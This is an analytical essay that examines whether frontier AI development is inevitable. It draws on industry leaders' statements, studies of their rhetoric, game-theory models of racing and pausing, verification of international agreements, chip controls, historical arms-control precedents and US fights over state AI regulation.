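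Pointing to AI's benefits is a different kind of argument from saying that it cannot be stopped. If nobody could prevent AI, nobody would need to argue that it is worth having, so a speaker who dwells on cures and growth is admitting that people might choose otherwise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, lists scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security as benefits. They concluded that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which is a judgment about what people ought to do, and others can disagree with it.

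### How far the euro comparison fits

Some of these statements fit the forms that Séville found in economic policy. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, wrote in a 2023 manifesto, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," a doctrine much like Thatcher's "one right way." Amodei's second and third steps resemble Blair's view of globalisation, in which any country that held back would lose the business to another.

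Speakers give the warning of ruin by describing a world in which the wrong country wins. In the *Washington Post* in July 2024, Altman asked whether the future would belong to AI led by the United States and its allies or to authoritarian AI, and wrote that there was "no third option". Like Merkel in her case for the safety net, he presented only two options and left out those in between, such as a treaty or a slower race.

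One way the comparison fails is that Merkel needed the Bundestag to approve the Greek loans, whereas no vote matters if AI has been inevitable since the transistor was invented.

Merkel also presented all of the danger as coming from refusing her policy. Amodei thinks AI itself might enslave or destroy humanity, but argues that nobody can stop it. People who believe him about the danger have a strong motive to look for an alternative, which people who believed Merkel lacked. Claims of necessity seem to calm people mainly when they can tolerate the outcome, so Amodei's is unlikely to reassure them.

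### "Better by careful people"

The most sincere version of the claim is an argument for taking part. In this argument, somebody will build powerful AI whether or not a given group of researchers joins in. If careful researchers stay away, careless ones will lead, set the standards and advise governments, so the careful ones should build it themselves, even if they would prefer that nobody did.

If the premise is true, abstaining would give up influence and prevent nothing. But whether a careful company should join also depends on whether joining makes the race more dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with a careless company in the lead and 6% with a careful one, and that by joining, the careful company gets a one-in-three chance of leading. Joining then lowers the risk from 10% to 8.7%. But if another competitor makes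 everyone hurry, and this adds two percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total becomes 10.7%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

Every company can also make the same argument about itself. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) recall in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to the risk of human extinction. OpenAI had presented its own work as a safer way to build AI. The result was two well-funded competitors instead of one company, although Anthropic's founders could reply that theirs is more careful.

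Outsiders can use the argument to judge whether a speaker is sincere. A company that builds AI only because others would do so anyway should welcome any rule that restricts everyone equally, since the rule removes its reason for hurrying. Amodei partly passes this test because he has supported export controls and some regulation of his own industry. A company that claims nobody can stop AI and also pays to defeat such rules probably has other reasons to build it.

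Critics doubt the claim because it is convenient for those who make it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of human-level AI adds "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. In its view, companies use the promise of human-level AI to attract investment, and governments use it as an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. Vertesi and colleagues call inevitability a "decoy". They argue that once people accept that the future is fixed, risky business decisions look necessary and each setback becomes a reason to invest more. They add that comparisons with the Manhattan Project leave out the scientists who later worked to limit nuclear weapons.

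These criticisms explain why executives would want people to believe the claim, but they don't show that it is false. The AI Now Institute also relied on a survey from early 2025, in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Progress since then has weakened that objection, but the institute's point about governments doesn't depend on it.

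### What studies of the texts found

Some researchers have studied larger sets of texts, because a few quotations cannot show how common such claims are. Pérez-Urbina started with nineteen executives and investors, chosen by their firms' market share, money or influence. He then analysed fourteen texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems.

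He labelled individual sentences, counted the labels per thousand words and gave the more forceful kinds double weight. In his example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, which count double, and four that stress efficiency. That is three and two per thousand words, so the text gets (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points for the doctrine. He then subtracted the points against the doctrine to get the text's overall score.

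On average, the texts moderately favoured the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were strongly in favour, and a 2023 speech by Amodei on safety rules was the most strongly against. Ten of the fourteen texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, and each time the author then managed, justified or resolved the worry in a way that supported the doctrine. Five of the seven authors favoured the doctrine more in their later text. Sundar Pichai of Google, for example, went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025.

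The study is useful evidence that executives disagree and that several changed their tone after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It is weaker evidence about whether they think AI is inevitable, because a single label covers descriptions of technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, and an author can call AI essential without thinking it unstoppable. Pérez-Urbina warns that, with two texts per person, a different score may also be due to a different audience. The study leaves out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind because they had published no text that met his criteria.

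Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos by Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, while DAIR studies the harm AI does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked whether each manifesto presented the future of AI as fixed or open to human choice. They concluded that all three were deterministic, because each predicts one outcome unless people adopt its remedy.

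Oldenburg and Papyshev give that "unless" too little weight. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR holds that people may refuse to build a harmful system at all. Both urge people to intervene before it is too late, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the outcome is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they argue that all three camps reduce many possible policies to one urgent choice. They also say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

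Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, make the argument closest to that of the critics of the euro rescue. They read 31 English-language texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release: thirteen by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared catastrophe, five by critics of both, and three that presented several views. They found that enthusiasts and catastrophists alike described a single, fast-approaching future and demanded immediate action. Parliaments and public debate are slow, so this urgency favours the experts and companies who claim to know what to do. The paper calls talk about AI a "depoliticising political mechanism", because it makes AI a public issue while discouraging the public from deciding anything about it.

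The parallel with the weekend of May 2010 is good, but the paper covers what commentators wrote, not how readers or parliaments responded. Its texts were chosen for their prominence, so they cannot show how often people in general talk this way. Some of its technical objections concern GPT-4, a model from 2023, and are now out of date. The paper also treats calls to halt AI as part of the same problem as calls to speed it up. Urgency may shorten debate in both cases, but parliaments would gain time from a pause and lose it in a faster race.

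### The companies propose limits

None of these studies covers 2026, when the heads of two leading companies began to talk about slowing down. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* noted that Amodei had called for coordination on "pacing the frontier". In January he had called substantial slowing untenable. He may regard pacing as the slight moderation he had always allowed, but in January that moderation depended on denying chips to autocracies, and by September it also involved coordination between companies.

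In November Pachocki published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, hoping to help "future pacing efforts" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The measure, perplexity, reflects how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, and stronger models score lower. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a level and not go beyond it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

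Altman and Brockman then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This implies that they think people can control whether superintelligence arrives, or at least that they themselves can choose not to build it.

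Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. It does not account for the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit and put more effort into that stage instead. Kaplan disputed how to measure the pace but took for granted that companies could control it.

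So the industry's leaders disagree, and some no longer say what they said in January. But neither company proposed to stop now. Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building in the same essay, and Pachocki's plan would have each company adopt the limits for itself, with nothing to restrain a rival that refused. Brockman has also been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the industry likes, according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, pointed to that lobbying when OpenAI released an earlier set of policy ideas, though he thought some of the ideas were good. The proposals are good evidence that these executives no longer consider the pace fixed, but it is much less certain that they would accept a binding limit.

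### Speakers whom no voter can remove

Merkel and Rajoy faced elections after telling voters there was no alternative, whereas Altman, Amodei and Huang answer to boards and investors. The public cannot vote them out, though people who object to what they are doing can stop buying their products or press a government to restrain them. Even a board may find it hard to act. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days because almost all of the staff had threatened to leave.

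The executives who make this forecast are also part of what it predicts. Amodei says that others will build powerful AI if his company does not, and when his competitors make the same argument, his company is one of the others. Quartz drew an uncomfortable thesis from his essay, that the prize is so great that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, the decision to slow down falls to people outside the race, but in 2025 the American government was telling the companies to speed up.

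## Whether frontier AI development can be slowed or steered

An executive who says that nobody can stop AI may be right. If so, governments should give up on bans and prepare for what is coming, even if the executive profits from that advice. But they might still be able to slow or steer it. Stopping frontier AI means ending work on stronger models, either permanently or until somebody lifts the ban. Slowing it means reaching the same abilities later. Steering it means changing what companies build, who may use it and with what safeguards, whatever the pace of development. Governments never stopped the car, but they made manufacturers fit seat belts and drivers pass a test.

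### Holding back alone and together

The usual argument that restraint is hopeless rests on competition between rivals, and a simple game shows how much of it is sound. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers represent how well each does overall, counting profit, power and the risk of disaster. A's result is listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
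|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a regulator always takes 2 from any developer who races. A developer who races alone ends up with 2, less than the 3 for holding back. One who races against another racer ends up with −1, less than the 0 for holding back. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, so both hold back and get 3, and the regulator never has to impose the penalty.

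So it can be true that no one can stop alone and false that no one can stop together.

The regulator can deter racing without catching every developer that races. Racing gains a developer 1, whatever the other developer does. If the penalty is 2 and the regulator catches racers with probability q, the average penalty for racing is 2q, so a developer does better by holding back if q is more than one half. If the penalty is 4, q only needs to be more than one quarter.

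Within one country, the government can regulate AI developers, and it can reward careful ones instead of punishing careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models technology races. In the model, punishment sometimes slowed unsafe developers and sometimes just reduced innovation. In several scenarios, rewards steered developers towards safety while also speeding up development.

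Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, which would make it harder for companies to reach the better result by private agreement. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with each other. But legislatures can amend competition law, and companies don't need a private agreement if the law limits the pace for all of them.

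### Agreements between rival countries

There is no world government to fine the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that a country could train a model in secret, that nobody may know which abilities are dangerous until a model has them, and that each side is most tempted to cheat once the other has stopped.

But a rival can punish cheating by racing again. In the game above, a developer who races in secret gets 4 if nobody notices, and 1 if the rival notices in time and races too. On average, cheating is worth less than holding back if the chance of discovery is above one in three.

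*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out a fuller version for a leading country and a follower. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one races while the other waits, the one that races gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most of it. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged its interests, would go undetected about two times in three.

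Neither country will pay more for inspections than the agreement is worth to it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so the time a cheating follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. As the leader's time to react shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but it could never begin if they cost twice as much.

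Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took the figures on speed and danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 19 months are not a forecast. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which has wrecked arms talks before. And in the model, both countries will still race if each expects the other to. The model is better evidence that a pause could last for a limited time than that anyone would agree to one.

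Faster inspections would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices in AI chips that could check compliance almost in real time. A country that broke the agreement would then have to gain a decisive advantage within hours. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes more sceptical contributions, which argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to human-level AI and propose new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

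Rivals may need no penalty at all if they are frightened enough of what they are building. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that want superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost everything. A state can race, with a 15% chance of losing control of the result if it wins, or pause to make the technology safe. For evenly matched states, pausing is the best response to a rival's pause if

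C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

C is how bad a loss of control would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and B is the head start from skipping precautions. In one of the paper's cases, where W = 1 and B = 1.5, both states race if C is below a threshold of about 1.6.

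By a similar formula, each state pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 8.9. Between the lower threshold and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does, so whether they pause or race depends on trust. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the lower threshold would fall to 0.8. A pause should therefore be easier to imagine for people who think losing an AI race would be bearable than for those who think the winner takes everything.

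The model is biased in favor of a pause because it assumes that pausing removes all the danger and that one of the two states still gets its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe a slowdown, though they call it a moratorium. Two of the seven researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

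People who disagree about the risk of disaster may also disagree about whether mutual caution is worthwhile. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, while two careful players earn 59 each. The pair therefore does better by being careful only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. The paper reports that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, and a government that thinks it is losing might do the same.

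An agreement also needs a willing partner, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes many Americans' assumption that China would never be one. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention superintelligence and focuses on getting industry to use the technology. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to reach human-level AI would require. In 2025, however, Alibaba's chief executive announced a path to superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion, and several other Chinese companies have similar ambitions.

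The Chinese government has recently shown more concern about the risks. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An essay is far short of a treaty with inspectors, but Amodei's third step, that authoritarian countries would keep going whatever the democracies did, is a forecast about a government that has not settled its policy.

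### What a leader can do alone

Even the modest claim that no one can stop alone is only partly true of a country that is ahead, because followers learn a great deal by copying. In Gan's model, when a follower is six months behind, about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs a full year to catch up.

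A leader that slows down without stopping can keep this up for much longer before the follower catches up. In the model, the leader normally spends half of its computing power on research into stronger AI. If it cut that share to about 0.85%, progress that would have taken 18 months would take almost 47, and the follower would catch up only at the end of that period. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

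These figures hold only if the follower's own research is far weaker than the leader's. If the leader halted, a follower with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. So a country with a large lead can slow down by itself without losing that lead, but one with a narrow lead over an equal rival can't do so for long.

### Chips, algorithms and published models

Hardware is the easiest part of frontier AI to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. The data centres that hold these chips use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide and depend on local consent, which some American towns have begun to refuse.

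The American government already uses this control against China. Chinese companies had got around limits on chip exports by renting computing power abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, November 2026). Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

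Even if the estimate is right, the rule won't slow frontier AI worldwide if American companies just use the time to get further ahead. The rule also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and doing so would weaken the controls later.

Better algorithms weaken them too, because companies then need fewer chips for the same result. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some record-breaking ones, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required companies to report models trained with more operations than that, so it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that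 rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a thirty-sixth as many in two years.

The day after Kaplan's disclosure, people on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about advanced AI, debated whether agreements based on counting chips could still work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements, because unmonitored data centres might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of Anthropic's models, and that the strongest could well have needed more computing power.

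Large data centres may also gain more from new algorithms than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A secret project with few chips would then gain little from published advances. Davidson thinks the effect is too small to rule out very rapid progress inside the big companies, but inspectors could find those companies.

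Regulators also have to decide what to limit. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of ability, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. The companies measured prediction on different data, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Kaplan's objection to a limit based on how well models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI's proposed limit would do some good but that other ways of slowing down would do more.

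Nobody can take back a model once its developer has published its weights. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from China and are some months behind the strongest American ones. So a government that wants to keep an ability away from criminals has at most a few months after the first company achieves it. This is strong evidence that the use of existing models cannot be stopped, but weaker evidence that frontier development cannot be slowed, because the open models also come from a small number of companies with large data centres, and limiting those companies would delay the open models too.

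### How earlier restraint worked and failed

Rivals have restrained dangerous technologies before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to a complete stop, since nearly every country joined it and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one of these chemicals were rising again, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, where production then fell. But conditions were favourable, because a few large companies made the chemicals, substitutes existed, and air measurements could reveal cheating.

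Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. North Korea signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their own arsenals. Each side could carry out inspections and would have had enough time to respond if the other cheated.

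The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a cautionary example. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) mentions the escape of pathogens from Soviet facilities. One such leak, of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed at least 66 people. The Soviet violation is unsurprising by the reasoning of the race game, because without inspections a country that breaks a ban has almost no chance of being caught and penalised.

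Scientists have also steered research themselves. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced the halt with safety rules, and genetic engineering later became a large industry. Most researchers later agreed not to edit the genes of human embryos that would become children. The scientist He Jiankui did so in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Few scientists have followed his example.

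These cases are strong evidence that people can restrain a powerful technology. AI is harder to restrain than most of the technologies involved because it could bring large profits as well as military power, and because people can copy a finished model in minutes. Its closest similarity to nuclear technology is its need for large, expensive facilities, though better algorithms may reduce that need each year.

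### When choices are still open

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit later fix those choices. Once people had built American suburbs around the car, for example, even those who disliked driving had to drive.

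Keeping Greece out of the euro in 2000 would have been easier than removing it in 2010, when wages, savings and debts were already in euros. Similarly, more than a billion people already use AI, and nobody is likely to take it away from them. But the systems that most worry Amodei and Altman do not exist yet, and neither do most of the data centres, laws and habits that would develop around them. Governments have more room to slow or steer those systems than Merkel had with the euro, though they know much less about what they would be preventing.

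Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible so that people can correct mistakes after they discover them, so his dilemma does not justify waiting. A company that has to test a model before release, or that keeps the weights private, can still withdraw it. Some in Silicon Valley prefer "permissionless innovation", in which companies launch new products without asking first. Dotson (2015) connects this idea with the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable. Under that policy, the period when people have the most choice about a product passes while they are still finding out what it does.

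Allan Dafoe, who directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defends a limited form of technological determinism. Most scholars use the term only to dismiss other people's views, which Dafoe thinks they do too quickly. In his account, technology creates new options, and military and economic competition pressures societies to adopt them. For example, Japan had restricted foreign trade and technology for more than two centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853. It could not resist them, and within fifteen years it had begun to modernise rapidly. Dafoe concludes that people who want to influence AI should work where they can have a lasting effect, such as on safety tests and international rules, rather than where competition will cancel out their efforts.

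This is a much better argument than the claim that AI has been inevitable since the transistor, because it explains what drives the technology forward. It also implies that this pressure would be weaker when competition is mild. Japan was able to keep its policy and delay the technology for more than two hundred years because no strong rival challenged it. Governments can also change the competition itself, as the penalty does in the race game. Dafoe's view therefore supports pessimism about one country stopping for good, but it is compatible with a joint slowdown and even supports steering.

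### Believing in the race

The sociologist Robert Merton used a bank to explain how a false belief can come true. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and it fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that many scenarios of the future leave out how people will interpret it.

Whether rivals can talk themselves into a race in this way depends on the game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A does better by racing whatever B does, so A's beliefs about B make no difference. But if racing alone were so dangerous that it brought only 2 instead of 4, each developer would do better to hold back if the other did, and would race only out of fear that the other would.

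Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A therefore holds back only if p is above one half. If a speech persuades each developer that the other will probably race, both will race, although neither wanted to and nothing about the technology has changed. The claim that AI cannot be stopped is most likely to be self-fulfilling in this middle range, where people fear the technology but fear each other more.

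Investment can also make the claim come true, because investors who think powerful AI is certain to arrive pay for the chips and data centres that bring it closer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the free world had to win the race, then started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

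In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that talk of an AI race could be dangerous whether or not there was one. Such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. The atomic bomb is a precedent for racing a rival that has dropped out. The Americans began to build it partly because they feared a German bomb. The Germans had largely given up by 1942, but the Americans carried on and tested theirs in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

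Some evidence suggests that the talk affects people in China too. In 2025 the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety measures. One remark can't show how much the talk has changed Chinese policy. Nobody has measured how much faster AI has advanced because people thought it unstoppable, and companies had many other reasons to build it.

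The same calculation favours restraint if each side thinks the other will probably hold back, since both can then do so without penalty. Politicians' promises are unlikely to persuade them of that, but regular inspections might, because each government could see what the other was doing.

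## What inevitability claims have done to AI lawmaking

A legislator who believes that nobody can slow AI has no reason to write a bill that would slow it, so the claim could end the debate before either side has won the argument. The United States is the best place to look for this effect, because the leading companies are there and its politicians have argued about AI in public since 2023. Some senators seem to have accepted the claim on trust, but there is much less evidence that the claim has protected the industry from regulation.

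### The genie in the Senate

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about fifteen hours of testimony by 21 witnesses, including Altman, Amodei and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and marked passages of one to six lines for recurring themes. Three beliefs kept coming up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in keeping with American values.

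William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because developers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Altman described only two options for his company, though he did not call AI inevitable. It could release its systems gradually, so that people had time to adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once.

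Leach's most important example is Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. At a July 2023 hearing, he mentioned that some experts wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law officers. Two witnesses at the hearing, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter that spring asking companies to pause for at least six months. Leach argues that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that no law to slow AI, or to shape it meaningfully, would ever pass. If so, he was predicting an outcome that depended partly on his own decisions.

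His words can also be read more kindly, because people who complain that there are no law officers usually want some. Two months later Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body before developing the most advanced models. Altman had himself suggested licensing at the first hearing. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill to bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in federal tests. A regulator that can refuse a licence can slow AI as well as steer it, so Blumenthal still supported strict regulation after giving up on a pause.

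The study has other weaknesses. Leach looked for industry narratives, guided by theorists who hold that power often works by shaping what people believe, and a reader with other expectations might have sorted the same passages differently. Leach doesn't count how often anyone called AI inevitable. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and in one place puts the number at ten of sixteen, but it lists 21 names, only eight of them labeled solely as industry. Some of the others with industry ties, such as Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, came as critics. One subcommittee held all the hearings, under a Democratic majority, in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

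The study also does not test whether the industry's claims changed any senator's mind. Booker used the genie metaphor in May 2023 and Dally used it in September, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally. Leach acknowledges in a footnote that the industry also gains influence by lobbying and funding academic research. Better evidence would be a case in which a legislator was preparing a bill to slow AI and dropped it after hearing that it was futile.

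### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

The longest fight over AI law in the United States has been about who may regulate AI. Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Voters elect Congress too, so moving a decision there does not by itself take it away from them. But Congress had passed no general law on AI. If it overrode the states' laws without replacing them, it would free the companies from most of the rules they faced.

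All fifty states considered AI legislation in 2025, and 38 of them adopted about 100 measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. In May of that year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget bill. The bill was about a thousand pages long and mostly concerned taxes and spending, which made it easy to avoid a debate about the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it.

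Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal money for internet infrastructure. According to Duffy's CNN report, *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, some technology executives argued that one federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that two White House technology advisers supported it. Anthropic lobbied against it.

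Some Republicans opposed the ban because they thought their states already had valuable AI laws and feared for the internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Others warned about deepfakes (realistic fake videos), lost jobs and states' rights, as reported in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Ted Cruz, who led the effort for the ban, agreed on a weaker version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, but she abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, opponents defeated the ban in open debate. Tene, in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, estimated that it would have stopped more than 1,000 state bills.

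Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pause state AI laws. Trump wrote online that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." He and the party's leaders pressed Congress to include the pause in the annual defence bill, but the negotiators left it out, according to Roll Call's *With executive order Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

### A presidential order

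Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He objected that state laws created fifty different sets of rules, that some forced developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulated business beyond the state's own borders.

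In the order, Trump accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry" and warned that state laws threatened to "stymie innovation". He never claimed there that AI was unstoppable, and both complaints assume that governments can slow it, so his argument was a warning of ruin.

The order created a task force of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws within 90 days and to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from the states that had them. It also told other agencies to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to pass such laws, or not to enforce them. Trump exempted child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI from the law he wanted Congress to pass.

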